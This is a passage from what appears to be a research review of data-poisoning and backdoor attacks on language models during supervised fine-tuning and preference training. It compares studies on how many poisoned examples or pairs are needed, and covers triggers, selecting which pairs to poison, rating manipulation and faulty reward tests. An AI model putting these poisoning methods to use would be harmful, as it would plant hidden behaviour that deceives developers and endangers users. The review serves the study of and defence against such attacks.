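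To get from gradients to the finished model, they divide by the curvature of the loss, which measures how tightly the data constrain each learned weight. If only a fraction q of the pairs involve some feature, the curvature in that direction is at most proportional to q. The limit on the model's change is then at least proportional to (K/N)/q, which is K divided by the number of pairs that involve the feature. The guarantee therefore depends on the subset rate rather than the overall poison rate, and it is weakest for rare topics, where a few hundred bad labels can be a large share of the data on that topic.

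## Instruction-tuning experiments that separate share from number

The early instruction-tuning studies didn't separate the share of poisoned data from the number of poisoned examples. Wan and colleagues found that as few as 100 poisoned examples could control the sentiment that T5, an older Google language model, attached to arbitrary phrases. Shu and colleagues tested no attack with fewer than 520 poisoned examples, so their experiments can't show whether fewer would have worked. Souly and colleagues reviewed earlier work on backdoors in post-training and found no study that measured how an attack's success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

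### Adding clean data to the same amount of poison

The claim that the number of poisoned documents matters most comes from pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. In those experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

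They then tested the idea in fine-tuning. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant from Meta that already refuses harmful requests, and tried to make it obey any harmful request that ended with three Latin-sounding words. Their training sets combined three kinds of example:

- harmless questions with ordinary answers
- harmful questions with refusals
- harmful questions that end with the trigger, with harmful answers

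The experiments varied the number of poisoned examples and raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with five runs of each combination. The attack's success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

They summarised the results with a fitted equation, in which n is the size of the dataset and P is the poison count:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^P)

According to this equation, the attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples for an 80 percent success rate in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The poison rate falls from 3 percent to 0.034 percent, while the count rises by three or four. The equation is only a rough guide. Its predicted success rate never exceeds 86 percent, but one model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 obeyed 96 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues also warn that many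 other equations would fit the same results, so this one is a weak basis for predictions about datasets with millions of examples.

They repeated the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again made little difference, although GPT-3.5 needed more poison than Llama. They couldn't find out why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains its models.

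One person could supply this many poisoned examples. The average InstructGPT contractor supplied about 320 SFT examples, several times what the Llama attack needed. Souly and colleagues say that adversaries might be able to infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that the feasibility of this is less well studied than that of poisoning the web.

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. In a second GPT-3.5 experiment, where the trigger made the model answer in German, Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting, and the number needed to exceed 80 percent success rose from 20 to 90. Adding a hundred times as much clean data had a much smaller effect. An outside attacker is unlikely to know the learning rate in advance.

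The attacks also depended on the order of the training data, and worked best when the poison was spread randomly through it. Poison at the start mostly failed because the clean training that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Poison at the end worked well with 100 or more examples if the learning rate stayed constant, but failed if the rate fell towards zero by the end of training. An attack at the end also needed fewer poisoned examples after 1,000 clean ones than after 10,000, so the amount of clean data can matter even for a backdoor. Twenty poisoned examples were enough at the start of training but not at the end, which remains unexplained. Most contributors couldn't exploit these effects, because the developer decides the order of the data.

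### What the matched refusals leave untested

In the Llama experiments, the number of clean refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples. A dataset with 100 poisoned examples therefore also had 100 clean refusals, whether it contained 1,000 examples in total or 100,000. The larger size lowered the overall poison rate from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, but the rate among harmful questions stayed at 50 percent.

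The clean data Souly and colleagues added were harmless questions and answers, which give the model little reason to refuse a harmful request. Their results are good evidence that adding unrelated data hardly weakens a backdoor. They don't show whether 100 poisoned examples would still work against 10,000 refusals, and a real developer may have many more. Tülu 3's SFT mixture has roughly 110,000 safety prompts, so 100 poisoned examples would be less than 0.1 percent of its safety data.

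The German experiment on GPT-3.5 partly fills this gap, because it had no matched examples. The clean examples were English questions with English answers, so each one taught the model to keep answering in English. Each poisoned example was an English question with the trigger added and an answer in German. Souly and colleagues used datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and in all three the attack's success rate passed 80 percent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9 percent of the smallest dataset and 0.09 percent of the largest.

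This is probably the best evidence in the paper that a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough in fine-tuning, because the relevant clean data grew a hundredfold. But Souly and colleagues ran each setting only one to three times, and the clean questions varied much less than those in a real training mixture. Answering in German is also a harmless behaviour that the model's developer had no reason to train against, whereas a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers has to overcome the model's earlier safety training.

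In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a similar pattern with an attack that would be easier to get past a reviewer. They added a single trigger word to harmful questions and gave only the answer "Sure", so the training data contained no harmful answers. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. With more than about 50 poisoned examples, the models almost always began with "Sure" when the trigger was present, and often continued with a harmful answer. The attack's success rate reached about 80 percent and then levelled off, with little difference between dataset sizes or model sizes. GPT-3.5 also learned to say "Sure", but usually stopped there.

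Tan and colleagues, at the company hydrox.ai, describe the attacker as a contractor, annotator or dataset provider whose poison makes up less than 1 percent of the data. Fifty poisoned examples are below that limit in their largest dataset, at 0.5 percent, but above it in their smallest, at 5 percent. They also matched each poisoned example with a clean refusal, so their experiment has the same gap as the Llama experiment by Souly and colleagues. Their experiment does suggest that an attacker doesn't need to write dangerous text, which would make poisoning easier for a contractor whose answers go through a safety filter.

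### An attack that depends on the share

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) got a different result with an attack that used no trigger. They instructed a "teacher" model to favour a particular subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and had it give short answers to ordinary prompts. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject and trained other models on the rest. These models still tended to name the chosen subject when asked for their favourite religion or country.

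Most of the experiments used only poisoned training data, but Draganov and colleagues also trained Google's Gemma-3 on mixtures of the pro-Catholic data and clean examples. Two mixtures that were each 40 percent poison worked equally well, although one had 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples and the other had 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. If only the number of poisoned examples mattered, the larger mixture should have worked better.

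Another comparison points the same way. A dataset of 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for stories, made the model name Catholicism more than half the time. A follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), reports that a dataset made up of equal parts poisoned answers and clean data had no effect. If that dataset had 10,000 examples, it would have contained 5,000 poisoned ones, the same number that had worked on their own.

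That second result makes the first harder to interpret. If a mixture with 50 percent poison has no effect, one with 40 percent would probably have very little, and two attacks that both barely work would look equal whatever the cause. The two mixtures also differed in size only by a factor of two, and the comparison covered one student model and one target. The comparison is reasonable evidence that share matters for this attack, but it is much less thorough than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, which covered a hundredfold range.

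The developer of a popular teacher model might be able to supply 40 percent of a training mixture. An annotator could supply only 2 or 3 percent, and these results give little reason to think that the attack would work at that level.

### Whether the trigger explains the difference

A reader of the follow-up post suggested an explanation. In an attack meant to change a model's behaviour broadly, every clean answer counteracts the attack by training the model to behave normally. Clean data do less to counteract a backdoor with a rare trigger, because none of the clean examples contain the trigger. This is the same distinction as in the voting calculation in the previous section.

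Other results fit this explanation. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) studied a similar untriggered attack, in which a teacher passes on a preference through apparently unrelated data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference almost disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. So clean data can greatly weaken an untriggered attack even when most of the data are poisoned.

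An untriggered attack can evidently work with very few poisoned examples when the clean data contains no honest examples of the targeted task to counteract them. Sun and colleagues used clean data of this kind in their experiments on poem and story tasks. With ten poisoned examples and no trigger, the mean success rate across 12 models was 38.8 percent, and 11 of the models exceeded 70 percent in at least one configuration.

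None of these experiments tests the explanation directly. The attacks by Souly and colleagues and by Draganov and colleagues differ in whether they use a trigger, but also in the behaviour they target, how visible the poison is, and the number of poisoned examples. Draganov and colleagues also built a backdoor version, which favoured Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan, but they always used 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples. A direct test would run the same attack with and without a trigger, keep the number of poisoned examples fixed, and add increasing amounts of relevant clean data to both.

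Clarke and colleagues came closest to this test, and their results were stranger than the explanation predicts. They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. For the clean data, the same model continued lists for other users without the German instruction. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the lists, and measured how often it answered ordinary questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael:

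| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Poison rate | Answers in German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 4.8% | 72% |
| 1,500 | 100,000 | 1.5% | 70% |
| 650 | 100,000 | 0.65% | 33% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 18% |
| 400 | 100,000 | 0.4% | 0% |

Adding clean data made the backdoor work. Training for just as many steps on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so the extra training steps weren't the reason. The model also kept answering in English when the prompt contained another name or no name.

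Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the tendency to use German. It mostly attaches the tendency to the task, which never comes up in an ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the model the same task without that tendency, which leaves the name as the better clue. Their regression model puts the fraction of the tendency that appears when a prompt contains the trigger at

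L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

Here P is the number of poisoned examples and C the number of clean ones. The value q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1, and the constants a and c represent the model's resistance to attaching the tendency to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Adding clean data of the same kind shrinks the last term, but no amount of it can raise L above 1 / (1 + c/P), a limit set by the number of poisoned examples. With a = 50, c = 1,500, q = 1 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L rises from about 3 percent with no clean data to 76 percent with 100,000 clean examples. This is close to the measured 72 percent, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Clarke and colleagues chose the constants to illustrate the pattern.

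The poison worked only when the clean data resembled it. When general instructions and answers replaced all the clean number lists, the model never answered in German. Removing the names from the data also eliminated the effect in all nine settings that Clarke and colleagues tried.

The matched refusals in the Llama experiments may therefore have helped the attacker. Each one shows the model refusing a harmful question without the trigger, and that contrast could teach it to associate harmful answers with the trigger. Adding 10,000 more refusals might weaken the backdoor, strengthen it or make little difference. An experimenter would have to vary the refusals separately to find out.

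More clean data did weaken the number-list attack at the lowest doses. With 500 poisoned lists and 25,000 clean ones, two runs peaked at 10 and 24 percent German. With 200,000 clean lists, they peaked at 0 and 2 percent. Runs with 1,500 poisoned lists peaked between 42 and 62 percent at every amount of clean data that Clarke and colleagues tested, up to 400,000 lists. The attack thus worked fairly consistently across amounts of clean data when the number of poisoned lists was comfortably above the minimum needed, but dilution could still make an attack near that minimum fail.

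The minimum itself is uncertain, and an attacker who aimed for exactly 500 examples would be relying on luck. A model trains on batches of examples, 128 at a time in most of these runs. Clarke and colleagues found that the smallest attacks weakened when the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64 produced no German. Even at a batch size of 128, three repeat runs peaked at 30, 0 and 0 percent.

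These counts also understate the model's exposure to the poison, because it trained on the data ten times. Clarke and colleagues got a similar result when the model trained once on 50,000 different poisoned lists, mixed with a million clean ones. The 500 lists near the minimum therefore amount to about 5,000 exposures, compared with 50 to 90 in the German experiment by Souly and colleagues, where the model trained on each example once. The difference is probably due in part to the content of the poison, which was German answers in the Souly experiment and only numbers in the Clarke experiment.

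Clean data can help even without hidden signals. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asked for the name of a bird and the answer gave an obsolete 19th-century name. At most 10 percent of the model's later answers to Michael sounded as if they came from the 19th century. After they added 20,000 examples in which other users received bird names still in use today, the share rose to 71.9 percent. When they trained a different model, Gemma-3-4b-it, on a dataset of the same total size with only 100 poisoned examples, the share was 7.7 percent. Their language-model experiments used two small models and mostly trained a small add-on to each model instead of all its weights, so it is unclear how often the effect would appear in a full post-training run.

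### Larger models and harder behaviours

Larger models often seem easier to poison. Souly and colleagues report that Bowen and colleagues (2024) reached this conclusion. Draganov and colleagues trained three sizes of Gemma-3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) on the same poisoned datasets for 30 public figures, and more of the attacks worked on the largest model. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which attacks models that write out their reasoning before answering, also found that success increased with model size. In the attack by Tan and colleagues, however, size made little difference once the poison count had passed the threshold.

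If larger models learn more from each poisoned example, that could partly explain why the number of poisoned examples needed stayed constant in pretraining. Souly and colleagues trained their larger models on more clean data, so the models' greater ability to learn from each example might have offset any dilution. They acknowledge that model size may have contributed. Model size can't explain their fine-tuning results, because there they varied the amount of clean data while using the same model.

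Souly and colleagues tested gibberish, a change of language and obedience to harmful requests, and they leave open whether a small number of poisoned examples is also enough for more complex behaviour. In the follow-up post, Draganov and colleagues consider this the key question for research on poisoning, but say that there is no good way yet to measure either the amount of poison or the difficulty of an attack. One reader objected that their idea of a "sophisticated" attack confuses the design of the poison with the difficulty of the behaviour, because even cleverly designed poison can't make a model do something beyond its abilities.

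For reasoning models, *Thought-Transfer* reports that attack success rose from zero with clean data to over 80 percent with 2 percent poison. This suggests that a fairly small share can be enough for a more indirect attack, but a curve plotted against the poison rate doesn't show whether the same number of examples would work in a larger dataset.

The best evidence on a harder behaviour comes from pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models to operate a computer through typed commands. Poisoned documents taught the models to download and run an attacker's program when they encountered a trigger. In one version, the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and poison made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining data. After clean post-training, the attack succeeded on 13.1 percent of test prompts for a model with 0.6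 billion parameters, 51.9 percent for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent for one with 4 billion. All three were trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned data, so this comparison isolates the effect of model size better than one in which larger models also get more data.

Hu and colleagues also tried fewer poisoned documents in a version of the attack triggered by a rare string of symbols. For the 4-billion-parameter model, success fell from 20 percent of prompts with about 500,000 poisoned documents to 1.4 percent with 2,500. They counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the malicious command, so the chance on a single attempt would be lower. They did only one run at each number of poisoned documents. They also kept the total amount of data fixed, so the experiment can't separate share from number. The models went through much more training after the poisoning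 than those that produced gibberish, which may partly explain the weaker effect. But 2,500 documents is ten times the 250 that worked for gibberish, so an attacker who wants a more complicated behaviour can't count on 250 being enough.

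## Experiments on preference data at low poison rates

Poisoned preference data affect the finished model less directly than poisoned SFT data, at least when the developer uses a reward model. In experiments, a few hundred pairs were enough to corrupt a reward model, but changing the finished model usually took thousands.

### How little it takes to corrupt a reward model

Rando and Tramèr measured the two steps separately. For the first, they trained reward models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters at several poison rates. They then checked how often each model gave the safer of two answers the higher score when the prompt contained their trigger, "SUDO":

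| Poison rate | Poisoned pairs | Accuracy with trigger, 7B | Accuracy with trigger, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | about 425 | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 27.2% | 28.4% |

At the lowest poison rate, 0.5 percent (212 pairs), the two models' average accuracy with the trigger present fell from about 75 to 44 percent, so they preferred the harmful answer more often than not. If the trigger had reversed every judgement, accuracy would have fallen to about 25 percent. The 0.5 percent rate caused about three-fifths of that drop, and 5 percent caused at least nine-tenths. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' accuracy stayed between 74 and 77 percent at every rate, so an ordinary test would not reveal the attack.

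These percentages count only which answer scored higher, not by how much. Rando and Tramèr found that as the poison rate rose, the reward models became more confident in their wrong judgements, and the trigger increasingly reversed even the judgements the models had been most certain about. A reward model at 0.5 percent poison is therefore less useful to the attacker than you would expect from its accuracy.

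Choosing the pairs carefully didn't reliably help the attacker. Rando and Tramèr gave one attacker a reward model trained on clean data and had it poison only the pairs with the greatest difference in harmfulness. At 3 percent, this worked better than random selection (29 percent accuracy for the smaller model, against 38 percent with random selection), but at 0.5 percent it worked worse (49 percent, against 43 percent).

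### Why the finished model needs more

Rando and Tramèr then used PPO to train language models against the smaller reward models, and compared the answers to 224 test prompts with and without "SUDO". For language models of both sizes, the backdoor appeared at a poison rate of 5 percent but not at 4 percent. When asked, with the trigger added, whether to run over someone standing in front of a car, the larger model trained with 4 percent poison only asked the user to repeat the question, while the one trained with 5 percent answered yes. Backdooring the finished language model thus took ten times the poison rate that had corrupted the reward model, and one person would need about a month of full-time work to label that much data.

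A malicious annotator chooses which of two existing answers the reward model should prefer, but does not control the new answers the language model writes during PPO. If the language model never writes a harmful answer to a prompt containing "SUDO", the reward model has nothing harmful to reward. More poisoned pairs make the reward model more confident and also put more triggered prompts into PPO. At a poison rate of 0.5 percent, only one prompt in 200 has the trigger. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF may also tolerate some dishonest labels because it already has to cope with honest annotators who disagree.

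They assume that the developer uses the same prompts to train the reward model and to run PPO. With new prompts for PPO, the language model would see the trigger "SUDO" at that stage only if the attacker had also inserted it into those prompts. A poison rate of 5% might then be too low.

Two changes lowered the poison rate needed for a backdoor to 3 percent, or about 1,280 pairs. One was to poison only conversations about murder, which gave a backdoor that worked well on that topic but poorly on others. The other was to run PPO for two passes over the prompts instead of one. The model then saw poisoned prompts about 2,550 times, compared with 2,130 times at 5 percent with a single pass, yet the backdoor was weaker. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. But the reward model was also less corrupted at 3 percent,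 which could explain the difference.

Rando and Tramèr also tried SFT alone on the poisoned data, at 5 and 10 percent, and got no backdoor that worked on new prompts. This seems to conflict with the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which a few dozen examples made Llama obey harmful requests. One likely reason is that Rando and Tramèr had weaker poison, because they had to use whichever answer an annotator had rejected, and many rejected answers are only slightly worse than the preferred ones. Souly and colleagues paired every triggered request with a harmful answer.

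At a 5 percent poison rate, the label-flipping attack in *RLHFPoison* made the finished model write longer answers. The second step, reinforcement learning with the poisoned reward model, was probably easier for this attack because a language model's answers to a prompt already vary in length, so a reward model that favours long answers has some to reward from the start.

### Promoting a name without a trigger

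In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen name in its answers to ordinary questions, without a trigger. They used six names, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and Planned Parenthood, and tried to plant both a favourable and an unfavourable opinion of each. They used Google's PaLM 2 to rewrite good answers to mention the name. Most of the poisoned pairs ranked a rewritten answer above one that the original data had rejected, and the others trained the reward model to favour the intended opinion.

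The experiments used two poisoned datasets. The larger, Stanford Human Preferences, contains about 349,000 pairs based on votes on the website Reddit, to which 3,500 poisoned pairs were added, or 1 percent. That rate applies only to the preference data. The developer in the experiment also used the dataset for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), keeping only the most popular reply to each of 39,000 prompts, and the poison added 2,000 examples to this smaller set, a rate of 5.1 percent. The other dataset was the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, which has one pair per prompt. There, 2,000 poisoned pairs made up 4.6 percent of the preference data, and 1,000 poisoned answers made up 2.3 percent of the SFT data.

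On the Reddit data, a clean reward model scored the rewritten answer above the original preferred answer 65 percent of the time, and a poisoned one did so 90 percent of the time. On Anthropic's data, poisoning raised that rate from 22 to 88 percent. Accuracy on ordinary pairs did not fall on either dataset.

An untriggered attack may not need more poison than this, because the honest data hardly contradict it. A pair in which neither answer mentions Coca-Cola gives no evidence about whether mentioning Coca-Cola is good, and pairs that mention a particular brand are rare. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, counted names in 160,800 pairs of Anthropic's data and found Tesla in only 56 of the preferred answers and Starbucks in 38. The subset rate, meaning the share of poisoned pairs among those that mention the brand, is therefore close to 100 percent, although the poison rate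 across the whole dataset is low.

Baumgärtner and colleagues trained the language model with best-of-N, a simpler method than PPO. In each of three rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model selected the best, and the language model trained on the selected answers. They counted an attack as successful if mentions with the intended opinion kept increasing and reached at least 10 percent of answers. Of 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. Ten of the 12 favourable attacks reached at least 95 percent. Unfavourable opinions were harder to plant, and five of the unfavourable attacks ended at 3 percent or less.

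Best-of-N makes it easy to see when the second step works. If a fraction p of the model's answers mention the name, the chance that at least one of 32 does so is

1 − (1 − p)³²

assuming that the answers are independent. For p = 0.1 percent the chance is about 3 percent, so a corrupted reward model rarely has a mention to choose. For p = 5.3 percent it is about 83 percent. Every attack succeeded in which more than 5.3 percent of the SFT model's answers mentioned the name with the right opinion. Once mentions are that common, each round of training on the winners makes them more common still. The poisoned SFT data gave the process its start, and Baumgärtner and colleagues expect an attack on only one of the two stages to fail in most cases.

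A developer will notice if a model mentions Coca-Cola in 95 percent of its answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can be too aggressive, and leave it to later work to limit the mentions to suitable prompts. Their results show that an attacker could have a large effect with a few thousand pairs, but they don't show that this effect would be useful to the attacker.

Tests with less poison covered only the reward model. With 1,000 poisoned pairs in Anthropic's data instead of 2,000, the reward model still preferred the rewritten answers 86 percent of the time, but it was much worse at distinguishing the intended opinion from the wrong one. When an answer mentioned the name with the wrong opinion, the reward model preferred an ordinary good answer only 21 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent with 2,000 pairs. A company that only wants its name mentioned could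 therefore need less poison than one that wants praise.

The attacker in these experiments writes the preferred answers, so an annotator who only ranks answers could not carry out the attack. The publisher of a preference dataset could carry it out, and could use a language model to produce 3,500 pairs cheaply.

### Whether DPO needs less poison

DPO removes the second step, so it should be easier to poison. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* that 0.5 percent poison is enough for a backdoor under DPO, against at least 4 percent under PPO. They used the same kind of attack as Rando and Tramèr, adding a trigger and swapping the two answers, and the same Anthropic data, so 0.5 percent is again about 212 pairs.

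The low figure depends on which 212 pairs the attacker poisons. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a model with DPO on the clean data. For each pair, they then calculated how much more that training had raised the preferred answer than the rejected one:

β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) )

They poisoned the pairs with the highest values, where clean training had pushed the model furthest towards the safe answer. The table gives their results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the model's answers to triggered prompts on a scale from 1 to 5, after two and after five passes over the training data.

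| Poison rate | Random pairs, two passes | Selected pairs, two passes | Random pairs, five passes | Selected pairs, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning 0.5 or even 1 percent of the pairs at random had no more effect than poisoning 0.1 percent. After five passes over the data, poisoning selected pairs at a rate of 0.5 percent had the same effect as poisoning random pairs at 4 percent. After two passes, the effect of selected pairs was barely distinguishable from that of random pairs at the same rate. An attacker with 212 pairs therefore needs to choose the right ones and needs the developer to train on them repeatedly.

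The comparison with PPO is also uneven. Pathmanathan and colleagues took the PPO figure from Rando and Tramèr instead of running PPO themselves. Rando and Tramèr poisoned random pairs, trained for one pass and found no backdoor at 4 percent. Pathmanathan and colleagues point out that DPO also needs about 4 to 5 percent when the poisoned pairs are random. DPO seems to differ from PPO in how much an attacker gains by selecting which pairs to poison. They suspect that PPO's two separate steps make a carefully chosen attack less effective.

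As with *RLHFPoison*, only an insider could make this selection exactly. An outsider could calculate the scores for a public dataset with a different open model, but the scores don't transfer well between models. The top 0.5 percent of pairs for Mistral and Gemma, two other models of about the same size, overlapped by 22 percent, and Llama's top pairs had almost nothing in common with either set. An attacker who used Gemma to choose 212 pairs for a developer who trains Mistral would therefore get about 47 of the 212 best pairs for Mistral. Pathmanathan and colleagues didn't test whether that is enough for the attack to work.

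Without a trigger, the attack needed far more poisoned data. Flipping the labels of a carefully selected 25 percent of the pairs had about the same effect as flipping 50 percent at random. Twenty-five percent is more than 10,000 pairs, which Pathmanathan and colleagues call impractical. The figure for random flips is close to what the voting calculation predicts. The contrast with *Best-of-Venom* is also expected, since every honest pair in the harmlessness data contradicts this attack.

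The backdoor became stronger when the developer made more passes over the data or used a weaker penalty for drift from the reference model (a lower β). An attacker normally can't control either setting.

### How the effect grows with the dose

Fu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using DPO to train 22 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. In one attack, they poisoned 3 percent of Anthropic's data, about 4,800 pairs, to make models mention Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration when a prompt ended with "What do you think?" In the other, they poisoned 5 percent of UltraFeedback, about 3,100 pairs, to make answers after the same trigger worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. That attack lowered helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, but honesty scores by less than 12 points.

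The effect of the same dose of the first attack varied widely between models. Averaged over the four names, mentions rose by 82 percentage points for Qwen-1.5-14b and by less than 1 point for Yi-1.5-9b. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others. The effect also depended on the target within a single model. Llama-3-8b's mentions of Trump rose by 86 percentage points, but its mentions of Tesla rose by only 6. Testing only one model and one target could therefore make a 3 percent poison rate look ample or useless.

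For three of the models, Fu and colleagues varied the poison rate from 0.01 to 5 percent, which is about 16 to 8,000 pairs. Their range therefore includes rates that one annotator could reach, and nobody needs to extrapolate to them. They found what they call a log-linear relationship between the rate r and the frequency f of mentions. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, the fitted equation is

log f = 143.37 r − 7.41

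If the logarithm is natural and r is a fraction, the equation gives these frequencies:

| Poison rate | Poisoned pairs | Predicted share of answers mentioning Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 161 | 0.07% |
| 0.5% | 804 | 0.12% |
| 1% | 1,608 | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4,824 | 4.5% |
| 5% | 8,040 | 79% |

The prediction at 3 percent is close to the increase of 5.6 points that Fu and colleagues measured, which supports this reading of the equation. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about 4.2, so the effect is negligible at low rates and grows rapidly as the rate rises. The equation suggests that 161 poisoned pairs would add one mention of Tesla in about 10,000 answers, yet Fu and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially alter a model's behaviour.

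The equations are rough. Three of the six predict that more than 100 percent of answers will mention the name at a 5 percent poison rate, so the true curve must flatten. The sweep also used only one dataset size, so it can't show whether the effect depends on the share of poisoned examples or on their number.

The bigger limitation is that the trigger, "What do you think?", is an ordinary phrase that honest users also write. Fu and colleagues tested other triggers while keeping the poison at 3 percent. Mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8b rose by 6 points with the original trigger, 7 with "please", 94 with "energy saving mode" and 97 with "SUDO". They conclude that triggers work best when they don't fit the surrounding text. A rare trigger might well succeed at a much lower poison rate than their equations imply, but they did not repeat the sweep of poison rates with one.

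The attacker can also leave some of the triggers out of the poisoned data. In another experiment, half of the poisoned prompts gave the current year as 2024 and half as 2025, while clean prompts gave 2022 or 2023. The models then also answered unhelpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2026 or 2027, and normally when it gave 2020 or 2021. An attacker who wants a backdoor to activate from some date onwards wouldn't have to supply examples for every later year.

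The attacker who plants names has to rewrite the preferred answer, like the attacker in *Best-of-Venom*, and also add the trigger to the prompt. Fu and colleagues say that in their setting annotators can flip labels and manipulate the data. That is closer to the access a dataset's publisher has than to the access of someone hired to rank finished answers.

### Steering a model through ratings

Users who rate a chatbot's answers face the same obstacle as an annotator under PPO, because the model writes the answers. Hilel and colleagues got around this by having the attacker tell the model to flip a coin and respond with one of two given statements, a true one or a false one. The model then produces the false statement about half the time. The attacker gives it a thumbs up when it does, and can give it a thumbs down when it produces the true one.

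Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, with KTO, a method that learns from single rated answers instead of pairs. They first planted facts about invented things, such as an African animal called a "wag". With 200 malicious ratings among 2,000, the trained model preferred the false statement to an innocent one in 51 percent of test questions, up from 5 percent. This rose to 65 percent when the attacker added an ordinary question, such as what a wag is, after the coin-flip instruction. It reached 97 percent when the attacker could write the model's answers directly, so control over the answers made the attack much more effective but wasn't necessary.

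In a second experiment, Hilel and colleagues planted false financial news, such as the cancellation of a new iPhone, and varied the numbers of malicious and ordinary ratings separately. With 2,000 ordinary ratings, adding 1,000 malicious ones raised the preference for the false headline from 27 to 85 percent. With 10,000 ordinary ratings, the same 1,000 raised it from 32 to 73 percent. The share of malicious ratings fell from a third to 9 percent, while the gain fell from 58 to 41 percentage points. The extra ordinary ratings therefore removed nearly a third of the gain, although Hilel and colleagues say that ordinary feedback has little mitigating effect. If only the share had mattered, the gain should have fallen much more.

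The attack probably benefited from ordinary ratings that had little to do with it. They came from UltraFeedback, which Zephyr had already trained on, and concerned general requests. A real chatbot's users would also ask about Apple and the stock market, and their ratings of the answers could count against a false headline.

The test is also easy for the attacker. Hilel and colleagues check which of two statements the model assigns a higher probability, so a model with no information about the subject might favor the false one about half the time. Assigning a higher probability to a false headline is a much smaller change than stating it to a user who asks for the news.

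Teaching the model to write malicious code took more ratings. Hilel and colleagues trained it to write code that switches off a security check when connecting to a financial service, and it preferred the insecure version in 53 percent of tests, up from at most 3 percent. They say this takes a few hundred ratings, but 2,000 of their 5,000 training examples (40 percent) were malicious. They tested only one small model and one training method, and note that commercial providers may already filter out such feedback.

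### Rewards from automatic checks

None of these experiments covers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a malicious supplier would plant a faulty test instead of a false preference. The same obstacle should apply there. Suppose a planted test accepts only programs with a particular security flaw, and one in 1,000 of the model's programs has that flaw. If the model writes eight programs for each problem, at least one will have the flaw about 0.8 percent of the time, so 500 planted problems would reward the flaw about four times in one pass through the data.

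An attacker could get around this by writing problems that invite the flaw. If the wording of a problem raises the chance of a flawed program to one in ten, a group of eight programs contains at least one flawed program about 57 percent of the time, and the flaw would be rewarded in about 285 groups across the same 500 problems. The model might still learn to write the flaw only when a problem invites it. Hilel and colleagues' coin-flip experiment suggests that such habits can carry over to ordinary requests, but it used ratings and a different training method.

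## Whether small poisons survive later training and data screening

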